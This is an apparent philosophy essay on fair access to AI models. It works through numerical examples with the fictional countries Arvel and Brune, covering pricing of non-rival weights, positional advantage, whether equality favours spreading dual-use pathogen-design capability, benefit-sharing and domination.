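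But the company could also meet this demand by serving nobody. If fairness requires only that whoever supplies some should supply all, a shutdown is fair, since neither country could complain of favouritism. To explain why the company should extend the service to Brune instead, a deontic egalitarian must add that the worse off have a claim to be made better off, or that people ought to benefit others when they can.

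## What changes when a good can be shared without being used up?

When Arvel and Brune shared a model, well-being in Arvel fell from 9 to 7 because both countries drew on the same chips. Suppose instead that the company could send Brune a copy of the model weights, and that Brune had idle computers to run them on. Arvel would stay at 9, and Brune might rise from 4 to 6. Total well-being would go up, the gap would shrink, and both countries would have at least 5. Utilitarians, telic egalitarians, prioritarians and sufficientarians would all tell the company to send the copy.

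Theories of fair distribution disagree about other goods largely because sharing those goods usually leaves somebody with less. If eight patients need a ward's five beds, three will go without, and a theory of fair shares has to specify which three. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that rules of property would have no point if nature gave everyone all they wanted, and he observed that people already left air and water in common. In the twentieth century, John Rawls counted moderate scarcity among the conditions under which questions of justice arise.

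Somebody has to make a non-rival good, so it isn't abundant in Hume's sense. But once it exists, the usual reason for turning someone away is missing. A nurse can refuse a patient a bed because someone else needs it more, but a company can't give that reason for refusing to hand over a copy of its weights. *Nonrivalry and Price Discrimination in Copyright Economics* (Conley and Yoo, 2009) describes a lighthouse whose lamp shines outside the visible spectrum, so only ships that have paid for special equipment can detect it. The lamp would burn no longer for fifty ships than for one, and ships without the equipment would be more likely to hit the rocks. This kind of exclusion wastes benefit, so whoever imposes it needs a separate justification.

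### Samuelson's condition

The economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a non-rival good a society should produce. As Conley and Yoo state his condition, production should expand until the total benefit of one more unit to everyone who uses the good equals the cost of producing that unit.

Take a model with three users. Another month of training would improve it slightly, and the improvement would be worth 3 to the first user, 2 to the second and 1 to the third. None of them would pay more than 3 for the month, but all three would get the better model, so the month is worth 6. The developer should go ahead if it costs 5 and should stop if it costs 7. If each further month brings a smaller improvement, training should end when

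MB₁ + MB₂ + MB₃ = MC

where each MB is one user's benefit from the last month and MC is what that month costs.

Inference compute is a rival good because an hour of computing power can go to only one user. Each user should therefore get more hours until the last one is worth what it costs (MB₁ = MB₂ = MB₃ = MC), without adding up benefits across users. A company that runs a hosted model has to decide both how good to make the model its users share and how to divide the computing hours among them.

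The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* explains that when the only choice is whether to produce a good at all, producing it can leave everyone better off if the sum of the most each user would pay exceeds the cost. If three users would pay at most 10, 4 and 1 for access to a model, the model is worth making at any cost below 15.

### Three users and one price

Suppose the model exists and serving another user costs nothing. All three users should then have it, for a total benefit of 15. But a seller who has to charge everyone the same price will set it to maximize revenue, not total benefit.

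| Price | Users served | Revenue | Total benefit if serving is free | Total benefit if each user costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 9 |

The seller earns most by charging 10, but that price excludes the second and third users, so 5 of the possible 15 points go to nobody.

Now suppose that the computing power for each user costs 2. Serving the third user provides a benefit of only 1, which lowers the total net benefit from 10 to 9, so the best outcome is to serve only the first two. The seller still charges 10, because that leaves a profit of 8, compared with 4 at the lower price. Turning away the third user now makes economic sense, but turning away the second is the same kind of waste as before.

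These verdicts measure the value of access by what people would pay for it. But the third user might be a village clinic that offers 1 because it has only 1 to spend. If its patients would gain more well-being from the model than richer people would lose by covering the cost, even a utilitarian would serve the clinic, and a prioritarian would do so more readily. Samuelson's condition tests efficiency, so a project can pass it even if all the gains go to the rich.

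### Equal permission, quality or quantity

Because weights are non-rival and inference compute is rival, "equal access" to a model could mean at least three things: equal *permission*, where the provider bars nobody; equal *quality*, where everyone gets the same model at the same speed; or equal *quantity*, where everyone gets the same amount of use. Providers can extend permission at almost no cost, but computing power limits the quality and quantity they can offer everyone.

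Suppose a provider has 1,000 users and enough chips to run its strong model for 1,000 hours a day. A smaller model needs a tenth of the computing power, so the same chips could run it for 10,000 hours. The provider could give each user either one hour a day of the strong model or ten hours of the small one. It could also give each user an equal share of computing power and let them choose how to use it. A translator might choose ten hours of the small model, and a chemist one hour of the strong one. The two would get unequal quality and unequal hours, but neither would have an obvious complaint.

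More use can sometimes make up for a weaker model. Sharp and colleagues cite findings that several limited agents can outperform a single more advanced one, especially when they use different models or tools. But they expect an agent's knowledge and reasoning to determine whether it can do complex, valuable work. If the small model can't solve the chemist's problem, using it for ten hours instead of one may not help.

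Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the same permission to use it, but how much they can use it depends on the chips they own. Publication can therefore help everyone and still widen the gap between them. Suppose Arvel and Brune are at (6, 4) when a university publishes a model. Arvel has large data centres and rises to 9, while Brune rises only to 5. Someone who cared only about the gap would have to regret the publication. Parfit's Moderates would welcome it, because they never let equality outweigh a gain that leaves nobody worse off.

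### Is access to the best models scarce?

In *Cut Off*, Leicht predicts that access to the most advanced AI will soon be scarce and selective. He wrote the essay after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that only a small group of companies could use Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. He expects a shortage of computing power, security concerns and US government involvement to restrict access further.

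Only the first is scarcity in the sense that matters here. A provider that turns a customer away on security grounds, or a government that withholds a model to gain leverage in trade talks, is refusing something it could supply. They may have good reasons, but they can't cite the shortage of chips.

Leicht contrasts AI with ordinary software. Microsoft could sell another licence at a low marginal cost, but each new customer for an advanced model uses a lot of computing power. He calls access to such a model a "zero-sum game". This is about right for a single day, when the number of chips is fixed, but too strong over several years, when many more data centres could be built, as Leicht recommends.

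He also answers people who expect AI to become cheap. Greater efficiency lowers the cost of last year's capability, he says, but the cost of the newest capability has risen for years. Sharp and colleagues, writing in August 2026, describe a compatible pattern in which the price of running models has been falling, but more capable models typically cost more for the same amount of text. If both accounts are right, scarcity will affect a firm that needs the best model much more than a student who needs a good one.

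High prices alone wouldn't prove Leicht's point, since the seller in the example charges 10 whether a user costs 0 or 2. Limits on use are better evidence, because a company with spare chips has little reason to stop a paying customer from using more. Leicht reports that developers have repeatedly reduced what they offer, that they subsidise consumer subscriptions, and that Anthropic was seeking capacity in other companies' data centres, including one run by its rival xAI. If a company charges less than its costs and still runs short of capacity, its product isn't free to supply. But Leicht doesn't give figures for prices or limits, and a shortage at one company in the spring of 2026 could also have come from underestimating demand.

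He expects a new model to reach everyone within a few months, but thinks many people won't be able to use it enough to benefit fully. If the reason is a shortage of chips, limiting one customer doesn't waste anything, because another customer gets the chip time. The provider still has to decide whose need is greater, as the nurse does with the beds.

### Who pays for the first copy?

The usual defence of exclusion is that without it nobody would pay for the good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of two people. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. But if anyone can listen without paying, each would do better to let the other pay, so neither pays and there is no station.

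Leicht has a similar worry about *distillation*, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. He says this partly explains how companies such as DeepSeek stay only six to nine months behind the leaders. He argues that a developer will struggle to recover its research costs if it has only six months before someone distils its model.

In the three-user example, suppose that serving users is free but developing the model costs 9. If everyone can copy the model immediately, the developer would lose 9, so it has no reason to start. If it can exclude people and charge 10, it makes a profit of 1, and one user gets a model that wouldn't otherwise exist. The net benefit is then 1, compared with 6 if all three could use the model. If development costs 12, the developer won't build the model, even though it would be worth 15 to the three users together, because the most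 it can earn by charging a single price is 10.

This argument is about consequences, so it doesn't show that developers have a right to their models as such. It doesn't apply when they would have done the work anyway, for instance because a government had already paid them. Someone who thinks people should control whatever they make needs a different argument, based on desert or property. Even that argument might show only that developers deserve a reward, which need not be control over who uses the model.

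The incentive argument also applies to some users more than others. The seller loses 10 by giving the first user a free copy, but nothing by giving one to the third, because she would never have paid 10. A developer could therefore give village clinics free access without reducing its income, as long as it could identify them and stop them from passing copies to paying customers. It could do this with a hosted service, but hardly if it handed out the weights. In this respect, keeping control of the weights could make it easier to offer access to the poor.

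A developer could go further and charge each user what access is worth to them. Prices of 10, 4 and 1 would bring in 15, enough to cover development costs of 12. Everyone would then have the model, but only because they paid different prices. Conley and Yoo think preventing creators from charging different prices would quite probably make society worse off. But the first user has an incentive to claim that access is worth only 1 to him.

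Companies partly solve this by selling different versions at different prices. A cheap version may be worse because it uses fewer chips. But if the provider has weakened it only so that richer customers won't choose it, the provider is again withholding something that would cost nothing to share.

Another option is for the government to pay for development and let people use the result for a price equal to the cost of serving them. Conley and Yoo describe proposals of this kind for creative works, often as prizes. The government then has to estimate what a model is worth. If people's taxes depend on how much they say they value it, they will tend to understate its value to them.

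Revenue from successful models also has to cover the cost of failed ones. If each attempt costs 5 and half of all attempts fail, a successful model must bring in 10 to make the attempts worthwhile. This supports continuing exclusion after a model has recovered its own cost, but it doesn't support permanent exclusion.

How long exclusion lasts also affects whether a developer can justify it to the people excluded. Rawls held that economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the worst off. If the price stays at 10 forever, the third user gains nothing directly from a model she can't use. If the price drops after a year to the cost of serving her, exclusion may have brought her a model that nobody would otherwise have made. Whether a year is too long depends on the use. Waiting a year for a translation tool is inconvenient, but a hospital that waits a year to find its security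 flaws may be attacked in the meantime.

### When sharing lowers the value of a copy

Copying a model leaves the first user's copy intact but can make it less valuable. In *Priority and Position*, Freiman (2014) gives the example of the soprano Maria Callas, who insisted that any opera house pay her one dollar more than its second-highest-paid singer. Two singers in the same company can't both be paid more than the other. The value of her extra dollar was positional, because it depended on what other singers received.

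*More on Positional Goods* (Brighouse, 2004) summarises an argument Harry Brighouse developed with Adam Swift that taking some of a positional good away from those with more can improve the absolute position of those with less. A prioritarian can therefore have a reason to level down a positional good without believing that equality is good in itself.

Suppose two construction firms, A and B, are bidding for a contract worth a profit of 100 to the winner. With equal tools, each has an even chance, so the bid is worth 50 to each on average. If only A can use a strong model, A's chance of winning rises to 80%. The model also reduces office costs by 5 for any firm that uses it, whether or not that firm wins. The table shows the average result for A, then for B.

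| | Neither has the model | Only A has it | Both have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is free to use | 50, 50 | 85, 20 | 55, 55 |
| The model costs each user 8 | 50, 50 | 77, 20 | 47, 47 |

If the model is free to use, taking it away from A lowers A's profit by 35 and raises B's by 30. This levels down access, because A loses the model and B doesn't get one. But it doesn't level down well-being, because B gains, so the levelling-down objection doesn't apply. A utilitarian who counted only these profits would still oppose it, since the total falls from 105 to 100. A prioritarian might support it if B's owners and workers were considerably worse off than A's. Brighouse and Swift also allow a justification based on fair competition, which B could invoke even if its owners were rich.

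Giving B the model makes the contest just as even, and both firms keep the savings in office work. So when copying is free, levelling up is better for both firms than levelling down. Many other positional goods are harder to level up. A developer can let a second firm use the same weights, but a government can't easily give every child the schooling of the best-educated tenth.

Computing costs can reverse that result. In the bottom row, the model costs each firm more than it saves in office work. Each firm still wants it, because A does better with it whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They both buy it, their chances remain even, and each ends up with 47 when it could have had 50. A rule that neither may use the model would make both better off. (The client might disagree, if the model also leads to better buildings.)

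There is some evidence that a better model gives its user this sort of edge. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents bought and sold goods for the company's employees for a week. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that 69 people took part in December 2025, each with a budget of $100, and that stronger models got better prices. People with weaker agents didn't realise they were losing out. The sums were small and the traders were colleagues, so the experiment can't show how much a model would help in bidding for a large contract. But it suggests that people with a positional disadvantage may not complain about it.

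### Could the losing firm gain from the inequality?

Freiman argues that many goods philosophers call positional aren't positional, because growth can help people with less even if their relative position stays the same. For example, a highly educated minority may start companies that employ everyone else. If making education more equal opened five jobs to less educated people but prevented six others from being created, it would worsen the job prospects it was meant to improve.

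The same could happen to firm B. Suppose A's use of the model leads to new kinds of building and so to more contracts, and B keeps winning a fifth of them by value. A fifth of 250 is 50, so B would be better off than in an even contest for the original contract only if the contracts were worth more than 250 in total. The market would have to grow to more than two and a half times its original size, which is impossible for a single contract but conceivable for an industry over a decade. Freiman accepts that such questions are empirical and claims only to shift the burden of proof.

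Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, finds it plausible that some inequality in education creates better jobs for the worse off, but unlikely that it does so however large the inequality becomes. He adds that we can often weaken the link between having more of a good and winning. The client in the example could give both firms the same drafting tool, or judge them on buildings they have already finished. A could then keep its model for other work, and B would have a fairer chance at the contract. This seems better than taking the model away from A, especially if A also uses it to make its buildings safer.

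Cass points out that neither growth nor a change of rules will help when a good consists in relative position, as first place in a race does. In Freiman's example, doubling everyone's votes doesn't give any more power to the people who have fewer. Sharp and colleagues expect that rich groups could use large numbers of agents to overwhelm public consultations. Influence over a consultation works much like votes. If every group doubled its agents, officials would have twice as much to read and nobody would have more influence. Limiting each resident to one submission would reduce the influence of those with the most agents and increase everyone else's.

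## Does a principle of equality endorse spreading the power to do harm?

Suppose a company has trained a model that can design both medicines and pathogens. A chemist could use it to design a molecule that kills a parasite, and someone else could use it to design a virus that spreads quickly and resists existing vaccines. Giving everyone a translation model would probably do no worse than leave some copies unused, but giving everyone this model would also give some people the means to start an epidemic.

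A critic of equality could argue as follows:

1. Equal access to a useful AI system is good in itself.
2. Access to this system includes the power to design pathogens.
3. So it is good in at least one way for everyone to have an equal power to design pathogens.

The critic's conclusion doesn't follow from the first step. An operation can be good and include pain without the pain being good in any way. So people who find the conclusion absurd can still keep the first step, which the critic hopes they will give up.

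The critic can repair the argument by starting from the broader premise that it is bad in one way whenever some people have a power that others lack, whatever the power is for. Hardly anyone would state such a principle, but people who value equal access to models for its own sake come close to it. To justify an exception for the power to design pathogens, they would have to appeal to what people do with models, and then they would be valuing access for its effects.

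To see what the principle would recommend, suppose Arvel and Brune both start at a well-being of 5. Medicines from the model add 3 points in any country that gets them. But each country that has the model may contain someone who will release a pathogen. Because diseases cross borders, the risk from each such country lowers well-being in both countries by 2 points on average.

| | Arvel | Brune | Who can design pathogens |
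|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the model | 5 | 5 | Nobody |
| Only Arvel has it, and keeps the medicines | 6 | 3 | Arvel |
| Both have it | 4 | 4 | Both |
| Only Arvel has it, but shares the medicines | 6 | 6 | Arvel |

Arvel loses nothing here by sharing the medicines, because Brune's use of a formula doesn't stop Arvel from using it too. Sharing them is the best policy for Brune and no worse than any other for Arvel. Yet someone who cared only about equal power would prefer that both countries have the model, even though each would be two points worse off than if Arvel shared only the medicines.

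### Equal lives or equal tools?

The most natural reply is that the critic's principle equalises the wrong thing. In *Equality of What?*, a 1979 lecture in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024), the economist Amartya Sen asked what egalitarians should equalise. Rawls had measured how well off people are by their *primary goods*, such as income, rights and opportunities. Sen saw an element of "fetishism" in this, because goods matter for what they do for people, and people differ in what they can do with them. A man who can't walk may have the same income as his neighbour and still be unable to get around.

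Similarly, a copy of the weights is more useful to a university hospital than to a village without a chemist. Equal access wouldn't even give people equal power to do harm. A virologist with a laboratory might be able to turn a design into a live virus, but most people couldn't, so equal access would mostly add to the power of people who already have the skills and equipment.

Sen proposed that people should be equal in their *basic capabilities*, such as being able to move about, get enough food and take part in the life of their community, whether or not they use AI to do so. If every ability counted, the ability to start an epidemic would count too, and the critic's argument would apply again. Sen counts only basic ones, and he accepts that their relative importance depends partly on a society's conventions. The case for leaving out pathogen design therefore rests on a judgement about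 which abilities matter in a human life, which the idea of equality alone can't provide. This is not a serious weakness, since any principle of equality needs a judgement about what matters.

Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, distinguishes two kinds of objection to proposals about what people should have in equal amounts. A *nonegalitarian* objection is that some other value limits how far we should pursue equality. An *egalitarian* objection is that people should be equal in something else. If equal access to models is the wrong kind of equality, an egalitarian can deny that an equal power to design pathogens is good at all, rather than having to argue that it is good but outweighed.

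Cohen himself proposes equal access to *advantage*, which includes welfare but is broader. He thinks egalitarians should remove disadvantages that people are not responsible for. He imagines a man who moves his arms easily but suffers severe pain afterwards, which only an expensive medicine can prevent. Cohen is sure that egalitarians would supply it. If the model could design a cheaper version, the man would need only the medicine and not access to the model.

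Equality of well-being could still favour giving someone the power to do harm if harming people made him happy. Suppose a man will be miserable unless he can release a virus. His misery seems to count in favour of letting him. Rawls held that someone who enjoys seeing others with less liberty has "no claim whatever to this enjoyment". Sen, who quotes him, points out that we can deny that only the amount of pleasure matters without going that far, since we could give such pleasures less weight instead of ignoring them. Giving them less weight isn't enough here, because the man's pleasure would still count slightly in favour of releasing the virus. An egalitarian has to ignore such pleasures completely, as in the principle that Cohen calls "equality of inoffensive welfare".

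Equality of well-being still favours giving Brune the model in some cases. If Arvel refuses to share its medicines, the choice is between (6, 3) and (4, 4). Having the model leaves Brune a point better off and closes the gap. But all of Brune's gain comes from the medicines, and the extra danger reduces it. An egalitarian therefore has a reason to look for a way to get the medicines to Brune without the model.

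### Does anyone have a claim to the means of wronging others?

An egalitarian might care more about fair treatment than about how well people's lives go. In *Treating Broome Fairly*, Piller describes John Broome's theory that fairness concerns people's *claims*. A claim is a reason for a person to receive a good that is also a duty owed to that person. For example, parents owe their children attention. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims should be satisfied equally. People can need things they have no claim to, as when Piller needs an onion for his dinner but hardly anyone owes him one.

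A sick person in Brune plausibly has a claim to medicine, but nobody seems to have a claim to the means of wronging others. If so, it is not unfair that some people cannot design pathogens.

But refusing to help a would-be poisoner is fair only if he has no claim at all to the model's help. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote Broome's view that "weaker claims require some satisfaction". On that view, even a slight claim would entitle him to some help.

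Broome's theory doesn't settle whether a chemist in Brune has a claim. As Piller explains, Broome leaves open where claims come from, and people can also disagree about what someone has a claim to. If patients have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young have a stronger claim to scarce treatment than the old, but if everyone has a claim to medical care, they may not. Similarly, the chemist might have a claim to medicines, to some tool for designing them, or to the same model that chemists in Arvel use.

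If a user has a claim to the model, she has a claim to something that could also produce a pathogen. Likewise, a cook who has paid for a knife has a claim to it, although he could stab someone with it. So it is too strong to say that nobody has a claim to the means of wronging others. A more careful version is that the harm a thing can do never gives anyone a claim to it, though its other uses may.

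The careful version of the principle is enough to answer the critic, because the power to design pathogens adds nothing to the case for equal access. But this version doesn't show that access should be unequal. The chemist still has a claim to the model, and anyone who denies her access needs a reason that outweighs that claim, such as the danger to everyone else.

### A liberty that everyone could have

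Kant, in *The Principles of Political Right*, held that people may seek happiness in their own way as long as they don't infringe the liberty of others to do the same. Rawls's principle of liberty, which Sen quotes, similarly holds that everyone should have as much basic liberty as is compatible with the same liberty for everyone else. Releasing a pathogen fails this test. *Immanuel Kant's Theory of Justice* gives the reason: every rational agent has a right to freedom, so a "right" to violate other people's rights would contradict the principle on which all rights depend.

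This rules out an equal *right* to harm, but not the equal *power* to harm that the critic's argument was about. A woman who keeps the model on her computer and designs only medicines with it infringes nobody's liberty. If everyone in Brune did the same, each person's liberty to have the model would be compatible with everyone else's.

Incompatibility arises only if some people who have the model will attack. If one person in a million would, a group of 100 chemists would almost certainly include no attacker, but Brune's ten million residents would include about ten. So the principle of equal liberty could forbid general possession only when combined with evidence about misuse and a view about how much risk people may impose on one another.

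Even then, the principle seems to support restricting everyone equally. If only chemists in Arvel may use the model, they have a liberty that others lack. One answer is to give everyone the right to apply for a licence on the same terms, as with driving. This would help a chemist in Brune only if the licence were open to her too.

### Letting safety outweigh equal power

A pluralist can accept the critic's conclusion that an equal power to design pathogens is good in one way, and still insist that safety matters more. Suppose she adds *e* points to any outcome in which the two countries have equal power. If both have the model, the score is 8 + *e*, compared with 12 if only Arvel has it and shares the medicines. She would prefer the first policy only if *e* were greater than 4.

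Even then, she wouldn't choose it if she could ban the model, because a ban brings the same equality and scores 10 + *e*. Equal power gives her no reason to prefer spreading the danger to removing it, however highly she values it.

So pluralists can avoid recommending the spread of dangerous power, but they concede the critic's point. They seem to have little reason to concede it, since a pluralist can balance equality of well-being against safety without giving equal power any weight of its own.

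### Giving the model to nobody

People have equal power whether everyone can design pathogens or nobody can. Piller explains that, on Broome's theory, people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly even if they all get nothing. Someone who objects to Arvel's advantage can therefore call for a ban instead of asking for a copy.

The levelling-down objection often doesn't apply to a ban, even though a ban may look like levelling down, because somebody benefits. If both countries have the model, they are at (4, 4), and a ban raises both to 5. If Arvel alone has it and keeps the medicines, Arvel loses one point under a ban and Brune gains two. Disarmament may work the same way, since two states that both give up a weapon lose the power to attack with it but no longer have to fear the other's.

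But neither country would give up the model alone. If Brune doesn't have it, Arvel is at 6 with the model and 5 without it. If Brune does have it, Arvel is at 4 with the model and 3 without it. Brune faces the same choice, so both keep the model and end up at 4, just as the two construction firms both bought a model and ended up worse off. The ban has to be enforceable because each country would gain by cheating.

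A ban on a dual-use model also takes away the medicines. If Arvel shared them instead, the outcome would be (6, 6), so the ban leaves both countries a point worse off. The levelling-down objection then applies in full to anyone who supports the ban for the sake of equal power.

A ban may also take more from some countries than from others. Suppose that many people in Brune have a parasite that the model could help to cure, so the medicines are worth 5 points there instead of 3. If both countries had the model, Arvel would be at 4 and Brune at 6. A ban would bring both to 5, so Arvel, the healthier country, would gain a point while Brune would lose one. A ban benefits people only if the danger it removes would harm them more than the medicines would help them.

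It's also doubtful that giving everyone nothing is perfectly fair. In *Fairness between competing claims*, Ben Saunders criticises Broome for holding that fairness doesn't itself require satisfying anyone's claims. If Saunders is right, a ban that leaves sick people untreated in both countries may be unfair to them even though it treats them alike.

Arvel and Brune could instead draw lots for the model. On Broome's theory, a lottery is less fair than giving the model to neither country but fairer than choosing one, because it gives both an equal chance. Piller notes that two competing states might still prefer that a prestigious project go to neither. Arvel and Brune would have a stronger reason for that preference, since the loser would also be exposed to the winner's power to design pathogens. A lottery could also give the model to the country that is worse at keeping it from criminals.

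### Defenders may need the same model

The power to design pathogens is harder to restrict because it also has beneficial uses. Researchers who want a vaccine to keep working may need to know which mutations would let a virus escape it, and a list of those mutations would also help someone trying to build such a virus. A model that refuses to discuss them is less useful to public health services as well as to attackers.

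This is the hardest problem for anyone who wants to separate fair access from dangerous access. The harm that the model can do gives nobody a claim to it, but Brune's health service may have a claim because it needs to protect people. If Arvel's health service has an equal claim, fairness counts against giving the model to Arvel alone. Kant's view also supports the defenders. According to *Immanuel Kant's Theory of Justice*, Kant held that anyone who claims a right also claims a right to defend their freedom by force. Such a right isn't worth much without the means of defence. An egalitarian who wants people to be equally secure, rather than equally armed, may also find that Brune can't be secure without the model.

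A ban also becomes less attractive. Suppose a criminal group already has a copy, so both countries lose another 2 points. Suppose too that a state with the model can prepare vaccines fast enough to halve its losses from all pathogens, and can halve the other state's losses by sharing them.

| | Arvel | Brune |
|---|---|---|
| Both states ban the model | 3 | 3 |
| Both states have it | 5 | 5 |
| Only Arvel has it, and shares medicines and vaccines | 6 | 6 |
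| Only Arvel has it, and shares medicines but not vaccines | 6 | 4 |

Without the criminals, the ban was better for both countries than both having the model. With them, it is the worst of the four policies, because the criminals ignore it and the states have given up their defence. Less effective vaccines would also change the order. With the criminals present, both states are better off if both have the model than if neither does, provided the vaccines prevent more than a sixth of their losses, compared with more than a quarter without the criminals.

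But this doesn't show that every defender needs the model. A vaccine formula is non-rival, so one laboratory can protect both countries, whereas a second copy of the model creates a second place from which a pathogen might come. That is why Arvel's sharing everything is better for both than each having its own copy. (A second laboratory might notice what the first one misses, which would narrow the difference.)

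The need for defence is therefore a good argument for somebody having the model, but it supports giving Brune the model only to the extent that Brune can't rely on Arvel. Brune would be at 5 with its own copy, and without one it would be at 6 if Arvel shared the vaccines and at 4 if Arvel kept them to itself. If Brune cares only about its average result, it should want its own copy whenever it thinks Arvel is more likely than not to keep the vaccines. Arvel is a point better off if Brune has no copy, so it has an incentive to promise vaccines whether or not it intends to share them.

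### Sharing the medicines and keeping the model

In 1959, Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the design without paying. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite this as an example of a company sharing a life-saving technology. Nobody can do much damage with a seat belt design, so Volvo could safely share the benefit by sharing the means of producing it.

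Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that people who draw on humanity's common stock of knowledge should contribute to it, at least by sharing ideas that could benefit everyone. They make an exception for dual-use technologies, where some restrictions on sharing may be necessary. In such cases, developers can instead offer people useful tools or services that don't carry the same risk.

This is consistent with their view that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They mean access to goods or services that a person can actually enjoy. The benefit can come through an intermediary such as a state, or as a share of the money the technology makes.

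But a "service" could take several forms. The company could send Brune finished medicines, design medicines for diseases that Brune's health ministry chooses, or let chemists in Brune send their own requests to a hosted model that refuses dangerous ones. The more control the service gives people in Brune, the more an attacker could do with it. Sending finished medicines comes closest to carrying no risk, but somebody still has to keep the model secure.

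Okolo, Reis and colleagues' *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* combines three aims: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology while building capacity, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. The last two conflict when a model can design both medicines and pathogens, because transferring the whole technology would spread the dangerous capability. Benefit-sharing would then have to rely more on redistributing economic gains.

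People in Brune would lose some autonomy under such an arrangement. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* lists technological self-determination and economic growth as separate reasons for sharing. Finished medicines can make a country healthier and richer while leaving it unable to develop anything itself. If the company also decides which diseases to work on, people in Brune get what the company thinks is good for them.

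Kant wrote that nobody has a right to compel him to be happy in the way they think best. A company that keeps its weights isn't strictly compelling anyone, because people in Brune can still try to build their own model. The complaint would be much stronger if Arvel stopped them. Letting Brune's ministry choose the diseases would give back some of the lost control. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh support developing applications together with people in places that markets have served badly.

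Withholding the model also makes it harder to scrutinise. Scientists in Brune can test a drug, but they can't find out what else the model might have designed. If the hosted version refuses a request, they can't easily tell whether the request was dangerous or would have led to a product that competes with the company's own. The company could let outside experts examine the full model under supervision, but every expert with full access could also design a pathogen.

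The hardest loss to measure is that of uses nobody has thought of yet, since a company can offer only the services it has thought of. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention that penicillin was a lucky discovery in a stray Petri dish, and that researchers can't know in advance which lines of work will succeed. They also cite research on "lost Einsteins", people who would have made important inventions if they had grown up with the means to do so. A botanist in Brune might have discovered that the model could also protect a local crop from a fungus. A hosted model would let her try, unless it refused her questions because they resembled an attempt to make the fungus more harmful. But an attacker could also use the freedom to experiment to look for harms that the company hasn't thought to block.

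### What each principle costs

Only people who believe that everyone should have equal powers, whatever the powers are for, have to see something good in everyone being able to design pathogens. Even they have just as much reason to want nobody to have this ability, since that would be equal too. Egalitarians can give up the principle of equal powers without giving up much that they care about.

The alternatives also have problems. If Arvel shares everything except the ability to design pathogens, both countries have a well-being of 6, and someone who cares only about equal well-being has no complaint. But Brune still lacks that ability and depends on Arvel's continued goodwill. To object to this, that person has to say that dependence makes life in Brune worse, or that people should have equal standing as well as equal well-being.

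A principle of equal liberty gives Brune some protection against attack, but it doesn't by itself give anyone there medicine. Someone who starts from people's claims can explain why sick people in Brune should get medicines and why a poisoner should get no help, but she still has to decide what to tell a chemist or a health service with a good claim to the same model.

The most defensible position seems to be equal concern for everyone's well-being and security. On this view, people have a claim to the model's benefits, but not to the model itself if the benefits can reach them in some other way. This position does not endorse spreading the power to do harm, but it accepts that some people will have a dangerous power that others lack. That inequality is much easier to accept if the people without the power can hold the others to their promises.

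## Does wide access protect people from domination or expose them to attack?

Suppose only one country, Arvel, has an AI model that can design both medicines and pathogens, and for ten years Arvel has sent another country, Brune, every medicine it promised. People in the two countries live equally well. But Brune's ministers now avoid criticising Arvel in public, vote with it in international bodies, and try to guess whether it will mind before they change a tariff, though Arvel has never asked them to do any of this.

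Political philosophers call Brune's condition *domination*. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) traces the idea to ancient Rome, where *dominatio* meant a slave's dependence on a master's will. A slave with an easygoing master might do much as he pleased, but he was still unfree because he acted by permission. The law protected a free person's ability to make a standard range of choices, whatever anyone else wanted. Brune is in something like the slave's position as long as Arvel could stop the medicines, or threaten it with a pathogen, without answering to anyone.

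Giving the model to Brune too, and perhaps to everyone else, would make Brune less dependent on Arvel, but it would also increase the number of people who could start an epidemic.

### Standing as equals

Relational egalitarians put freedom from domination ahead of equal shares. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argued that egalitarians should aim to end oppression and create a community whose members relate to one another as equals, rather than try to cancel out the effects of luck. On her view, a chemist doesn't wrong her neighbour by having a better AI model than he does. A landlord whose AI agents can find something to use against any tenant is more worrying, because his tenants may become afraid to complain about the heating.

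O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, collects several objections to inequality. It can mark people as inferior, give some of them power over others, weaken self-respect, encourage servility and spoil the goodwill between members of a society. He argues that someone who objects for these reasons is neither a telic nor a deontic egalitarian in Parfit's sense, because she thinks inequality makes an outcome worse even if nobody did wrong, but doesn't think it is bad in itself.

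O'Neill thinks this case for equality goes deeper than the similar-sounding utilitarian one, that money does more good in the hands of the poor, because stigma and servility are themselves failures to live as equals. The ministers' caution is a small example. If switching off Arvel's model would let them speak freely again, it would benefit people in Brune even if nobody's health improved. A relational egalitarian could therefore see something good in switching it off without facing the levelling-down objection.

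It is less clear how much power amounts to domination. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* cites Pettit's best-known definition, on which one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in certain of the other's choices. A mugger in an empty park has that capacity for a few minutes. If that is enough, domination is everywhere and the word no longer identifies what was wrong with slavery. If the mugger dominates only when he attacks, the theory is about interference rather than the capacity to interfere.

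The problem is worse for a model that can design pathogens. If merely being able to harm people counts as dominating them, giving the model to all ten million people in Brune would make each of them dominate all the others. It seems more natural to say that a stranger with an engineered virus is dangerous but doesn't dominate anyone, since nobody knows what he wants or tries to please him. On that view, the main danger shifts from domination to attack as access widens from a few people to many.

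### When agents replace people

Sharp and colleagues use the term *agentic inequality* for the differences in power and outcomes that may arise from gaps in the availability, quality and quantity of AI agents. Even if everyone had an agent, people could still be very unequal because some had better agents or more of them.

An agent's quality includes its intelligence, speed, reliability, access to tools and disposition. An aggressive disposition, for example, may help in a negotiation but hurt in customer service. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tools to matter most, because tools determine whether an agent can act or only give advice. A tenant and a landlord might use the same model, but the landlord's agent could be much more useful if it can search a private database of rents. The cloud companies, software platforms and banks that control access to such tools can therefore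 make other people's agents better or worse.

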